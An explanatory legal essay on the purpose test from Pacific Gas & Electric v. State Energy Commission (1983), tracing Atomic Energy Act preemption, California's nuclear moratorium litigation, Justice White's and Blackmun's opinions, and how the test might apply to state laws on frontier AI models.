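# The Purpose Test from Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission and State AI Laws

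## Federal preemption, the Atomic Energy Act and California's 1976 nuclear laws

The purpose test is a rule of United States constitutional law about when a state may stop the building of nuclear power plants. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), usually shortened to *Pacific Gas*. The Court upheld a California moratorium on new plants because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic. The same moratorium would be invalid if a state imposed it out of concern for radiological safety, which Congress has left to the federal government. The rule may also come to matter for artificial intelligence (AI). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that put duties on developers of the most capable AI models, with the stated aim of reducing catastrophic risk, meaning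 mass casualties or very large damage. No federal statute yet reserves AI safety to the federal government. If Congress passed one, and courts read it as they read the Atomic Energy Act, these state laws could be void because of their stated aim.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to them. The displacement of state law under this clause is called preemption.

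Express preemption occurs when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws the statute displaces. For example, the Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding their own labeling requirements, and in *Jones v. Rath Packing Co.* (1977) the Supreme Court relied on that wording to set aside a California net-weight rule for packaged bacon.

Where Congress has been less explicit, courts have to infer its intent. They find field preemption when Congress has reserved a whole subject to the federal government, so that even state rules consistent with federal law are void. *State Power and Preemption in the Nuclear Energy Field* (1984), a law journal note on *Pacific Gas*, gives *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941) as an early case. There the Supreme Court struck down a state alien registration law that did not contradict the federal rules, because Congress had already set up a detailed registration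 scheme of its own.

Conflict preemption applies only when nobody can comply with both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In *Perez v. Campbell* (1971), Arizona refused driving licenses to uninsured motorists who had not paid court judgments after accidents, even when a federal bankruptcy had wiped out the debt. The Court held that federal bankruptcy law preempted the rule regardless of Arizona's purpose, which was to deter irresponsible driving rather than to help creditors collect.

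Courts applying these doctrines start with a presumption in the states' favor, which comes from *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), a dispute over whether a state could regulate federally licensed warehouses. Because states had long regulated warehouses, the Court began by assuming that Congress had not displaced their police powers, the general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare, "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." The presumption can be overcome, and the warehouse owner in *Rice* still won on the matters that the federal statute covered.

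The presumption is awkward to apply to nuclear power. Nuclear plants generate electricity, and many states had utility commissions by 1920, but the plants also use a technology that the federal government invented, owned and for years kept to itself.

### The division of authority in the Atomic Energy Act

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and until 1954 the use, control and ownership of nuclear technology remained a federal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended it. Private companies could now build, own and operate reactors under AEC licenses. The AEC had exclusive jurisdiction over who could possess and use nuclear materials, but no authority over the generation of electricity as such, or over whether a given plant was worth building. (In 1974 Congress passed the licensing work to a successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC.)

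Under Section 271 of the 1954 Act, federal, state and local agencies keep whatever authority they had over the "generation, sale, or transmission of electric power" from licensed nuclear plants. Senator Hickenlooper, who managed the bill in the Senate, summarized the idea as "electricity is electricity." In the House, Representative Yates asked whether the AEC would have to decide if the public needed a proposed reactor. Representative Cole replied that existing authorities regulated that question and that the bill did not affect it.

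Over the next five years states began to register and regulate sources of radiation, and nobody was sure how far they could go. Congress answered in 1959 with section 274. Three of its subsections matter here:

- Subsection (b) lets the federal agency hand control of less hazardous nuclear materials to a state by agreement with its governor.
- Subsection (c) lists what the agency may not hand over. The list includes the construction and operation of nuclear plants and the disposal of the more dangerous wastes.
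- Subsection (k) preserves the authority of states "to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards."

Section 271 and subsection (c) divide authority by activity, so the usual regulators oversee electricity sales and the federal agency oversees reactor construction. Subsection (k) added a division based on the state's reason for acting. If two states adopted the same rule for the same kind of plant, one rule could survive and the other fail because the states had different reasons. The AEC's general manager gave zoning as an example at the time, telling Congress that courts could uphold some zoning requirements with purposes other than radiation protection, even if they incidentally affected federal licensees.

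Subsection (k) also excludes only one safety purpose, protection against radiation. The Senate report on the 1959 bill described the states as keeping power over licensees for "manifold health, safety, and economic purposes other than radiation protection." A state could regulate a nuclear plant to address ordinary fire or traffic risks, but not to protect against radiation.

Congress chose not to specify the exact line between federal and state authority. A draft of the section would have declared state laws on the control of radiation hazards inapplicable unless the state had signed an agreement. The committee agreed to remove that sentence at the AEC's request. The AEC explained that it did not want states to share control of radiation, but did want courts to have room to judge state laws "on the fringe of the preempted area."

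That left it unclear whether a state could forbid the construction of a nuclear plant because the plant would cost too much. Construction is on the federal list in subsection (c), but cost is a purpose that subsection (k) leaves to the states.

The early cases did not force judges to choose between readings of section 274, because the rules at issue were aimed at radiation and failed on any reading. In *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1971), a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's limits on radioactive discharges, which were stricter than the AEC's, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. In December 1978, a federal court in New York voided a city ordinance that required Columbia University to get a municipal health certificate to run its research reactor. The city defended the ordinance as a land-use measure, but the Environmental Law Reporter's *Preemption Under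 the Atomic Energy Act* (1979) recounts that officials had given the public health implications of running a reactor as its purpose in the city's own explanatory notes.

### The spent-fuel problem

California's law was harder to classify because the waste problem behind it involved both safety and economics. Operators must periodically replace a reactor's fuel. The spent fuel is intensely radioactive, and they generally keep it in a pool of water at the site. The industry had built small pools because it expected that reprocessing plants would soon take the fuel away and recover usable material from it. Reprocessing did not develop as expected, and the pools began to fill. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had accumulated by 1983, and the total was projected to reach 72,000 tons by 2000.

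A full spent fuel pool can force a reactor to shut down, because the operator may have nowhere to put the next batch of spent fuel, or no room for the entire core when an inspection or emergency requires unloading it. No reactor had shut down for this reason by 1982, largely because utilities had expanded their storage, but federal officials were warning Congress about the risk almost every year.

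Larger pools would not have been enough, because the waste remains radioactive for thousands of years and needs permanent disposal. Engineers had studied burying it in salt deposits or the deep seabed, storing it beneath the ice of Greenland or Antarctica, and launching it into space. The federal government had not approved any of these methods.

Without a method for disposing of nuclear waste, badly stored waste may leak and harm people and the environment. A utility may also spend a billion dollars on a plant and then have to close it for lack of storage, leaving its customers or shareholders to pay for the loss. A state that refuses new plants until a disposal method exists could therefore be concerned about safety, cost, or both.

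The NRC had already taken a position on safety. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that permanent waste disposal was possible. The NRC refused, citing progress on disposal facilities and the interim storage then available.

### Proposition 15 and the 1976 laws

The Warren-Alquist Act of 1974 requires a utility to get a certificate from California's five-member Energy Commission before building any type of power plant. The first round of review can last up to 12 months and the second up to 18.

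In June 1976 Californians were due to vote on Proposition 15, a citizens' initiative that went much further than the state's 1976 nuclear laws. It would ultimately have barred nuclear plants from the state unless the federal cap on liability for nuclear accidents was removed and the state legislature found that reactor safety systems were adequate and that nuclear waste could be stored without danger to the public. Those two findings would have required California to judge radiological safety for itself.

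A committee of the State Assembly, the legislature's lower house, drafted a set of bills as an alternative. In its report, *Reassessment of Nuclear Energy in California*, the committee noted that the industry and its critics disagreed about whether a given method of waste disposal would be safe, but that both conceded no federally approved method existed. The committee called the lack of an approved method "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety-related." It argued that without one, waste would "clog" the fuel cycle and drive up costs. The committee said its bills did not address the safety of disposal and required only that the federal government choose and accept some method.

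The legislature passed the bills one week before the vote and provided that they would not take effect if Proposition 15 succeeded. Voters rejected the initiative, and the bills became amendments to the Warren-Alquist Act.

The most important of the 1976 laws is section 25524.2, the moratorium. It bars the Energy Commission from certifying any new nuclear plant until the Commission finds that a demonstrated technology exists for the permanent disposal of high-level nuclear waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved that technology. The Commission must then report its finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days before certifying a plant, during which either house may reject the finding. Utilities may keep filing applications in the meantime, and the Commission must process them.

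Section 25524.1(b) covers interim storage of spent fuel. For each proposed plant, the Commission must determine that there will be "adequate capacity" to store the fuel when the plant needs it, and the utility must always keep enough free space on site to hold the full reactor core.

One companion provision made new plants that needed fuel reprocessing wait for a federally approved technology. Another made new plants wait for a study of building reactors underground or behind earth banks. The study was to consider whether such designs were necessary for "enhancing the public health and safety." This reference to safety was awkward for California, which would soon defend the package as economic.

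### Two district courts and the Ninth Circuit

In January 1978 the Energy Commission announced that it could not make the disposal finding, and the moratorium began to have a practical effect. Three months later California's Attorney General concluded that federal law preempted the nuclear laws, because they were aimed primarily at radiation hazards and because they blocked the spread of nuclear energy that Congress wanted. In May, San Diego Gas & Electric abandoned Sundesert, a planned plant in southern California. The company cited its failure to win an exemption from the nuclear laws and state regulators' refusal to let it raise its rates.

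Two lawsuits followed. In the first, *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*, the key plaintiff was Robert Thornberry, an engineer who had lost a job on the Sundesert project. Judge Enright of the Southern District of California ruled for Thornberry in March 1979. California had argued that section 25524.2 protected its residents from paying for plants that might later have to close. Enright looked at the law's effect on the subjects that section 274(c) reserves to the NRC and did not treat the stated purpose as decisive. If it were decisive, he reasoned, Minnesota could have saved its limits on radioactive discharges in *Northern States* by describing them as a way to reduce the future medical costs of cancer. California was also relying on a legislative committee report, and Enright quoted a warning from *Perez* that legislatures could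 nullify federal statutes merely by "publishing a legislative committee report articulating some state interest or policy."

Enright also relied on conflict preemption. He reasoned that Congress wanted nuclear energy developed and that fifty moratoriums like California's would defeat that policy. States had some power to regulate, but "the power to regulate is not necessarily the power to prohibit."

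The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison filed the second suit, which became *Pacific Gas*, in 1978. They challenged the nuclear laws and much of the state's certification system. Planning and building a nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before it could file its first notice with the Commission. Judge Real of the Eastern District ruled for the utilities in 1980. He read *Northern States* as giving the federal government exclusive control over the construction and operation of reactors, and thought it "just too much" to treat section 274(k) as a broad surrender of that control. His ruling struck down the nuclear laws, along with many of the ordinary certification rules as applied to nuclear plants.

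The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard both cases together and reversed both judgments in October 1981. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission* (1981), it held that only the utilities could sue, because Thornberry had not shown that a victory would bring the job back. Most of the utilities' objections came too early, including the one to section 25524.1(b), since nobody could know whether the Commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. Their challenge to the moratorium was not too early, because the moratorium already prevented any new plant and utilities could not sensibly spend millions in the hope that a court would one day remove it.

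On the merits, Judge Fletcher's opinion read section 274 in the states' favor, holding that the specific language of sections 271 and 274(k) controlled the general language of 274(c). The court concluded that Congress had preempted only the regulation of radiation hazards, so the moratorium's validity depended on its purpose. To determine that purpose, the court relied heavily on the Assembly committee's report and on the contrast with Proposition 15. Proposition 15 would have made California judge whether a disposal method was safe, while section 25524.2 left that judgment to federal officials, so California was concerned "not with the adequacy of the method, but rather with its existence." The evidence of purpose came largely from the legislators who had proposed the bills, although the statute's deference to federal approval supported their account.

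The Ninth Circuit also rejected Enright's second ground. It found no intent in the Atomic Energy Act to promote nuclear power "at all costs." It pointed to later statutes that gave states more say, including the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which let states set stricter limits than the NRC's on radioactive air emissions. The utilities appealed, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether their challenges to sections 25524.2 and 25524.1(b) were ripe and whether the Atomic Energy Act preempted those provisions.

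## How the Supreme Court applied the purpose test in 1983

The Supreme Court heard argument on January 17, 1983, and ruled on April 20. All nine justices voted to uphold the moratorium in section 25524.2. Justice Byron White wrote for seven. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed with the result but would have let a state ban nuclear plants for safety reasons too. Page numbers below refer to volume 461 of the *United States Reports*, the Court's official series, where the case begins at page 190 and White's opinion at page 193.

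The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the Ninth Circuit that the moratorium was ready for decision and the interim storage rule was not (200-203). White thought it would have been useful to know what California meant by a "demonstrated technology," but the Court did not need to know this to decide whether federal law preempted the moratorium.

The utilities, supported by the federal government, argued that the moratorium fell within the field reserved to federal regulators, that it conflicted with federal decisions about nuclear waste, and that it frustrated the federal aim of developing nuclear power (204). The purpose test comes from White's answer to the first argument.

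### What each side conceded

By the time of the hearing, nobody disputed that a state could turn down a nuclear plant because of its cost. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission* (1983), the utilities' lawyer, John McDonough, accepted that a state could refuse a plant that it did not need or that was too expensive, as long as it applied the same standard to coal and hydroelectric plants. He argued that a state could rule out hydroelectric plants entirely but not nuclear plants, because Congress had shown a strong intention that utilities should build nuclear plants.

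Louis Claiborne, arguing for the federal government, said there would be "no quarrel" with a temporary ban if California could show that nuclear plants would make electricity too expensive for consumers. But he denied that California had enacted such a ban, because the moratorium would end once a disposal system existed, and that system would not change the cost of producing electricity. California's stated worry was that plants might have to shut down. Claiborne called this a pretext and said California was second-guessing the federal judgment that the waste problem would be solved.

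Laurence Tribe, for California, replied that the federal and state governments were answering different questions. The NRC could safely keep licensing plants without a disposal method because it could order them to close if the waste had nowhere to go. Closing a plant would protect people from radiation but leave the state short of electricity. Chief Justice Burger suggested that investors would bear the loss. Tribe answered that utilities would pass much of it on through higher rates, and that even if shareholders paid for everything, California would still lack the power it had counted on.

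Tribe argued that a plant could be safe enough for the NRC to license and still be a bad investment for California because nobody knew where the waste would go. White's opinion relies on the same distinction between safety and economics.

### The authority that states kept

White began with the Atomic Energy Act as a whole (205-212). Nothing in it requires a state to build or authorize nuclear plants. The NRC does not base its decisions on economics, and in 1982 it repealed its rules on whether a utility could afford the plant it proposed. If states could not judge need and cost either, nobody would, and White found it "almost inconceivable" that Congress had meant to leave such a vacuum (208). *Preemption*, an article on the case in the *Natural Resources Journal*, says that striking down California's law would likely have left the utilities to determine the state's energy needs and programs.

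White read section 274(k) more narrowly than the Ninth Circuit, which had treated it and section 271 as Congress's authorization for state regulation. He pointed out that section 274(k) limits only the effect of section 274 itself and does not grant states any power (210). He used it as evidence that Congress still held to the division it had made in 1954, which put the federal government in charge of nuclear safety and the states in charge of electricity. On this view, California's power to refuse a plant because of its cost was the power states had always had over utilities.

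None of this was "particularly controversial," White wrote (212). The difficulty was in deciding on which side of the division the moratorium fell.

### Rules about how a plant is built or run

White began by stressing that the moratorium did not try to regulate the construction or operation of a nuclear plant. If it had, it would have been void "even if enacted out of nonsafety concerns," because the NRC has exclusive authority over both (212). California appeared to concede this.

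Suppose a state set the thickness of a reactor's containment walls to help local cement makers. The purpose would be purely economic, but the rule would still be void because it would regulate how a utility builds a reactor.

White's rule on construction and operation gave the federal government what it wanted and was less favorable to the states than the Ninth Circuit's holding, which depended on purpose alone. Read literally, that holding would let the rule about containment walls stand. Claiborne had warned the justices about this consequence. He called section 274(k) "inartfully worded" and said that Congress could not have meant to let states regulate every aspect of a plant so long as they had some motive other than radiation.

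A ban on new plants may seem to regulate their construction. The section provided that no new nuclear plant would be "permitted land use" in the state until the disposal condition was met. When Justice Stevens asked what that meant, Claiborne said that a utility could neither build a plant nor operate one. The utilities had argued that the moratorium was therefore void whether or not it was a safety law, because the NRC regulated both construction and operation.

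White did not explain here why they were wrong, but a later footnote suggests the reason (223, note 34). He wrote that the moratorium did not interfere with the type of plant a utility could build, and that state rules affecting the construction and operation of federally approved plants "would pose a different case." A state's purpose therefore matters only when it decides whether to have nuclear plants, over which it has some power, and not when it regulates how a utility builds and runs them.

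### A moratorium grounded in safety

California also argued more broadly that although a state could not regulate the safety of nuclear plants, it could prohibit new ones until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. If the Court had accepted this argument, California's purpose would have been irrelevant. White rejected it (212). He wrote that Congress had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns," except for limited powers it had expressly given to the states, such as regulating radioactive air pollution from plants. State safety rules outside those powers were therefore barred even if they did not contradict federal ones.

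White used the *Rice* test for an occupied field, which is whether the state wants to act on a matter "in any way regulated by the Federal Act." Federal law regulates nuclear safety, so a state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns falls squarely within the prohibited field" (213).

White gave two more reasons why a safety moratorium would be void. A state's judgment that nuclear power was not safe enough to develop further would contradict the NRC's judgment that construction could continue while the waste problem remained unsolved. It would also conflict with the Act's goal of making nuclear technology safe enough for widespread use. Since California won the case, the Court did not strictly need any of these statements about safety moratoriums to reach its result.

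### The search for a nonsafety rationale

White ruled out safety as a ground for the moratorium, then wrote that the Court had to determine "whether there is a nonsafety rationale" for it (213).

White's main evidence was *Reassessment of nuclear energy in California* (1976), a report by the California Assembly Committee on Resources, Land Use, and Energy, which had proposed the bills. He repeated the report's statements that the waste problem was largely economic and that the bills did not directly address the safety of disposal.

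White then quoted the Ninth Circuit's distinction between the existence of a disposal method and its adequacy (214). A state concerned with adequacy would examine a proposed method, such as burial in salt, and decide for itself whether the waste would stay contained. Proposition 15 would have required such a judgment. A state concerned with existence would ask only whether the responsible federal agency has approved a method and whether the technology has been demonstrated. If so, plants will have somewhere to send their waste and are less likely to close early.

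*Denial of Land Use to New Nuclear Powerplants in California* (Mata, 1978) had described the section in similar terms while it was still new. The disposal process had to be technologically available but did not have to be in operation, and the Energy Commission was to look to the federal agency for confirmation. But Mata also wrote that the state nuclear laws of the period, including California's, had a "focus on public safety," so at least one early reader did not see them as mainly economic.

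The distinction between existence and adequacy is good evidence of who was to judge the safety of disposal but weaker evidence of why California wanted to wait. A legislature that feared radiation but trusted federal experts could have written the same condition. White had just said that a state may not hold up construction until the federal government satisfies the state's safety concerns, and a moratorium that waited for federal approval would do that if its purpose were safety. So the distinction could not save the law without separate evidence of an economic purpose.

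Either house of California's legislature could also reject the Commission's finding, so the state had not left everything to federal officials. Claiborne told the justices that certification would have to wait until the legislature was satisfied with the federal solution. The legislature could therefore refuse a federally approved method because it thought the method unsafe. White mentioned this power when he described the statute (198) but did not discuss it when he considered purpose. Instead, he said that the Court usually places "considerable confidence" in a federal appeals court's interpretation of state law, and then asked whether the utilities had given good reason to depart from this one.

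### The utilities' four objections

The utilities and their supporters raised four objections to the economic reading, and White answered them on pages 214 to 216.

The utilities argued that the section showed no concern with economics, because the moratorium would end when a disposal method existed, however expensive it was. White called this view "overly myopic." He reasoned that nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the federal government had settled on a method. After that, the utilities and the California Public Utilities Commission could calculate it, and the fear that operating reactors would have to close should largely disappear.

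The utilities also argued that a state worried about cost would have stopped them from building nuclear plants in other states, since California customers could end up paying for those too. Justice White saw no sign that any California utility was planning such a plant, and he said a legislature does not have to deal with hypothetical problems.

The Public Utilities Commission could already reject a nuclear plant on economic grounds, so the utilities asked why the state also needed a moratorium. White replied that a state may make the same decision once, by statute, for all plants. The uncertainty about waste did not vary from plant to plant, so a general rule made sense.

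Finally, the utilities argued that the Court should presume the section had the same purpose as the measures related to it. The section had grown out of the campaign over Proposition 15, which referred to harm to the land and people of California, and the legislature had passed it alongside the provision on underground reactors, which mentioned public health and safety. White answered that those other laws were not before the Court, that voters had rejected Proposition 15, and that the origins of these measures did not "taint" the rest of the Warren-Alquist Act.

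White's replies about plants in other states and about the Public Utilities Commission show that California's conduct was consistent with an economic purpose, but not that this was its actual purpose. His reply about cost estimates goes further, because it connects the statute's condition to a financial risk that the condition would reduce. His reply about Proposition 15 is the least satisfying on the evidence. If the question was what moved the legislators, the campaign that prompted them to act was plainly relevant, whether or not the initiative passed.

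### Why the Court did not look for the true motive

White acknowledged that the evidence was "subject to varying interpretation." He then gave two reasons for not trying to discover California's "true motive" (216).

One reason was that a legislature's motive is hard to establish. White cited *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about the burning of draft cards, in which the Court had refused to treat Congress's alleged motive as grounds for striking down a law. Legislators who vote for the same bill may have different reasons for doing so.

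The other reason was specific to electricity. States had kept enough authority over power plants to stop nuclear construction anyway, by refusing on economic grounds to certify each proposed plant. An inquiry into motive would therefore be "particularly pointless." If a court struck down the moratorium because legislators had secretly feared radiation, the state could still reject the next application by citing its cost. White thought Congress should deal with any state that misused this authority.

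White concluded that the Court would "accept California's avowed economic purpose as the rationale" for the moratorium, which therefore lay outside the occupied field (216). The Court accepted the purpose California stated after checking that the statute was compatible with it. White did not say that the Court had found the purpose to be economic.

The argument about certification depends on states' power to refuse individual plants for economic reasons. Where a state has no other lawful way to reach the same result, looking into its motive would not be pointless in White's sense, and the only remaining objection would be that motive is hard to prove.

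### Why the conflict arguments failed

A law outside an occupied field can still be void if it conflicts with federal law. The utilities had relied on *Perez*, in which the Court struck down Arizona's driving license rule despite the state's good reasons for it. White agreed in a footnote (216-217, note 28) that a state law may not frustrate a federal one merely because the legislature had some other purpose. But *Perez* involved an actual conflict, because Arizona enforced debts that federal bankruptcy law had discharged. The case would matter here only if the moratorium also actually conflicted with federal law. An economic purpose could therefore take California's law out of the field of nuclear safety, but it could not excuse a conflict.

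The utilities first argued that California's law conflicted with the NRC's 1977 decision to keep licensing reactors before a disposal method existed. White answered that the NRC's approval means that it is safe to go ahead with a plant, not that it is "economically wise to do so" (218). An NRC license permits a utility to build but does not require it to, so a utility can comply with both governments by not building. The NRC had never considered whether reactors were sound investments while the waste problem was unsolved, because nobody had asked it to. California had not set its own standards for waste disposal and accepted that developing and licensing the disposal technology was a federal job (219).

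White had said earlier that a safety moratorium would contradict the same NRC decision. The two statements are consistent if a law conflicts with that decision because of the judgment behind it. A state that calls nuclear power too dangerous disagrees with the NRC about safety. One that calls it too risky an investment answers a question the NRC left open, though in practice a utility cannot build a nuclear plant in either state.

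President Reagan signed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 on January 7, 1983, ten days before the hearing. The Act authorized federal repositories for high-level waste, set a schedule for them, and provided for up to 1,900 metric tons of federal interim storage. McDonough and Claiborne argued that it confirmed federal responsibility for the nuclear waste problem and strengthened their case. Tribe called the interim storage a small backup, about 3 percent of what the Department of Energy expected the country to need by 2000. He also said that Congress could not solve a technological problem by passing a law.

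The Court gave more weight to a provision that Congress had removed from the bill. Senator McClure had proposed an amendment declaring that the Act satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology to exist. This would have met California's condition even if no technology had been approved. The Senate adopted the amendment without debate in April 1982, but witnesses at later House hearings urged its removal so that it would not affect this case. The House committee left it out, and Representative Ottinger, who managed the bill, told the House that the omission was meant to ensure "that there be no preemption." The final law followed the House version (220).

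At the hearing, Justice Rehnquist had remarked that the Court had never given much weight to bills Congress did not pass. White agreed that courts should hesitate to infer anything from a failure to act, but he thought it improper to read into the Act something that Congress had considered and rejected. The Act might persuade California that the federal commitment was now sufficient, but the state could still decide that for itself. One could also read the Act as a solution for existing reactors that did not require anyone to build more.

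**The promotion of nuclear power.** White took this argument more seriously than the Ninth Circuit had. He was unconvinced by its suggestion that Congress's outlook had changed since 1974, when Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation (221-222). He noted that Congress had since extended the cap on liability for nuclear accidents and restricted the use of oil and natural gas in new power plants. He concluded that promoting nuclear power was still a primary purpose of the Atomic Energy Act.

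But White agreed with the Ninth Circuit that Congress did not want nuclear power "at all costs" (222). Congress had let the states decide, on economic grounds, whether to have a nuclear plant or one that burned fossil fuel, and a state does not obstruct federal policy merely by using a power that Congress left to it. White conceded that the utilities' argument had "considerable force," but states had enough authority to slow or even stop the development of nuclear power for economic reasons. If that undercut a federal objective, it was up to Congress to rethink the division of authority (223).

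White also had to distinguish *First Iowa Hydro-Electric Cooperative v. FPC* (1946), which held that the developer of a hydroelectric dam could get a federal license without first meeting the requirements for an Iowa permit. Congress had made the Federal Power Commission responsible for comprehensive planning of such projects, and Iowa's requirements would have forced the developer to build a smaller project than the commission thought adequate. The NRC has no comparable planning role (223, note 34).

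### The test and three ways to read it

The opinion gives an order of questions for any state law on nuclear plants:

1. Does the law regulate how a utility builds or operates a plant? If so, it is void whatever its purpose.
2. If it is a moratorium on new plants, is it grounded in radiological safety, or does it have a nonsafety rationale? A moratorium grounded in safety is void. One with a nonsafety rationale is outside the occupied field.
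3. Does a law outside the field actually conflict with federal law? If so, it is void, even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety.

The purpose test distinguishes moratoriums grounded in safety from those with a nonsafety rationale, but a moratorium can fit both descriptions. Many legislators may vote for one because they fear both an accident and the expense. White did not say how a court should rule in that case. The answer depends on which fact about the law a court is supposed to look for, and his wording supports three possibilities.

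On the actual-motive reading, a court asks what really moved the legislators. The phrase "grounded in safety concerns" supports this reading because it suggests the real basis of the law. Blackmun also read the majority this way. He wrote that the Court had found that California was not "motivated" by safety concerns (223), and he criticized the test as one of legislative motive. This reading is difficult to reconcile with page 216, where White gave two reasons for not inquiring into motive and then did not do so.

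**Avowed purpose.** A court could instead ask what reason the state gives for its law. This reading is closest to White's conclusion, where he accepted California's "avowed economic purpose." It also respects both of his reasons for not examining motive, because a court can read a committee report without guessing what scores of legislators were thinking. But White first considered whether the terms of the statute fitted the economic explanation, and he would have had little reason to answer four objections on that point if the state's word had been enough.

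The most lenient reading asks only whether someone could reasonably defend the law on grounds other than safety. White asked whether "a" nonsafety rationale existed, and most of his replies to the utilities show only that an economic purpose was possible. But under this reading, the rule against safety moratoriums would block almost nothing. Nuclear accidents and leaking waste are expensive, so a competent lawyer could find an economic rationale for nearly any moratorium, including one that the legislature had passed out of fear of radiation.

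The avowed-purpose reading fits the opinion best, provided it also requires the court to check whether the statute is compatible with the purpose the state gives. That check was not demanding in 1983.

### One moratorium with three preambles

Suppose three states copy the operative words of section 25524.2. Each refuses to certify a new nuclear plant until its energy commission finds that a demonstrated, federally approved technology exists for disposing of high-level waste. The first state adds a preamble saying that nuclear waste endangers its people and land. The second adds one saying that plants with nowhere to send their waste may have to close, at great expense to customers. The third gives no reason.

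The effect on a utility is the same in all three states. The Independent Institute (2026), a think tank critical of California's moratorium, argues that the moratorium has ruled out even the possibility of a new plant there, but accepts that nobody can know whether a utility would otherwise have built one. None of the three laws tells a utility how to build or run a reactor, so none breaks the rule on construction and operation. Whether a court upholds each law then depends on how it reads the purpose test.

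| | Actual motive | Avowed purpose | Any plausible nonsafety rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety preamble | Void, unless other evidence shows that cost was the real reason | Void | Valid |
| Cost preamble | Valid, unless other evidence shows that safety was the real reason | Valid | Valid |
| No preamble | Depends on the evidence of motive | Depends on what the state has said elsewhere | Valid |

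The safety preamble is the hardest case for the most lenient reading. That reading would uphold the law because the risk that plants will close is as real in this state as in the others, which makes an economic rationale available. But White said that a moratorium openly based on safety "falls squarely within the prohibited field." He also said that such a law would contradict the NRC's judgment, so it would probably fail as a conflict even if a court placed it outside the field.

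With the cost preamble, the result could change only if courts looked for the actual motive. The utilities might then point to a frightened public, speeches about meltdowns, or a companion law about public health. If courts considered only the avowed purpose, this evidence would matter little, just as Proposition 15 did not matter to Justice White.

The state with no preamble is the closest to California. White relied on a committee report and on the position California had taken in court, not on a statement of purpose in section 25524.2. He did not say whether either source would have been enough alone. If a state's lawyers can supply the avowed purpose years after the vote, a law passed without a stated reason is unlikely to fail the test. If the purpose has to appear in the record from the time of enactment, a state with the same statute but no such committee report could lose.

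## Criticisms of judging a state law by its motive, and the replies

Justices Blackmun and Stevens would have upheld the moratorium in all three of these states, including the one whose preamble says that nuclear waste endangers its people. They joined White's opinion except where he suggested that a state may not ban new plants out of concern for safety. Blackmun called this suggestion unnecessary and "wrong in several respects" (224).

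### Blackmun's case for letting states refuse for any reason

Blackmun's concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court decision (223-229) answers each of the three reasons White gave for holding a safety moratorium void.

White's first reason was that Congress had occupied the entire field of nuclear safety. Blackmun thought the field covered only how a utility must build and run a plant to protect people from radiation. He pointed out that White had described the federal role in these narrower terms a few pages earlier. States had always chosen which technologies would supply their electricity. Applying the standard from *Rice*, Blackmun saw no "clear and manifest purpose" in Congress to make the states "blind to whatever special dangers are posed by nuclear plants" (225).

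White also said that a safety moratorium would contradict the NRC's judgment that construction could continue. Blackmun replied that a utility could obey both governments, because the NRC had found it safe to build but had not told any state to build. White had used the same point to uphold the economic moratorium, and it applies equally to a safety moratorium. Blackmun said there would be a real conflict if the NRC halted construction and a state went ahead anyway.

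The third reason was that a safety moratorium would obstruct the Atomic Energy Act's goal of widespread nuclear power. Blackmun replied that Congress wanted to create a private nuclear industry, which did not exist in 1954, so that states would have another source of energy to choose from, not to make them buy its product. Congress had also left the states several ways to keep plants out, such as siting rules stricter than the NRC's or stricter limits on radioactive air emissions.

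Blackmun's best argument is probably in a footnote, where he wrote that the degree to which a moratorium hampers the spread of nuclear power "does not depend on the motives of its framers" (227, note 3). If California's ban did not obstruct Congress's goal, the same ban passed out of fear would not obstruct it either.

White could answer that Congress had allowed states to slow nuclear power for economic reasons but not for safety reasons. That answer works only if Congress had already barred states from refusing nuclear plants on safety grounds, which is what the first reason was supposed to prove. So the disagreement is about how much of the field Congress had occupied.

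In Blackmun's view, the state makes the "threshold decision" whether to allow nuclear plants at all, and the NRC decides how to build and run them (225-226). A state could refuse every reactor because it feared a meltdown, but it could not choose the emergency cooling system for a reactor it allowed. Blackmun concluded that Congress had made nuclear power available and that "a State may decline that option for any reason" (229).

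This division has a weak point, because a state that may refuse a plant for any reason can also set conditions for allowing one. Suppose a state bans all reactors until utilities adopt a particular containment design. Formally, the state has only decided whether to allow plants, but in practice it is telling utilities how to build them. Blackmun did not say how a court should treat such a condition.

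Blackmun also did not discuss section 274(k), which is the best textual evidence that Congress cared why a state acted. He relied instead on section 271, which does not mention purpose.

Hope Babcock, writing decades later about Vermont's attempt to close a reactor, took a view similar to Blackmun's. Babcock found it persuasive that the Act neither requires anyone to use nuclear power nor contains an express preemption clause. White had conceded the first point. The lack of an express clause is weaker support, because field preemption does not require one.

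### Many legislators and no single motive

Legal scholars raised several objections to the majority's test. One is that a legislature has no motive to find. A law's motive would have to be the legislators' reasons for voting for it, but those reasons differ from one legislator to another, and one legislator may have several. There is no accepted rule for combining these reasons into a single motive.

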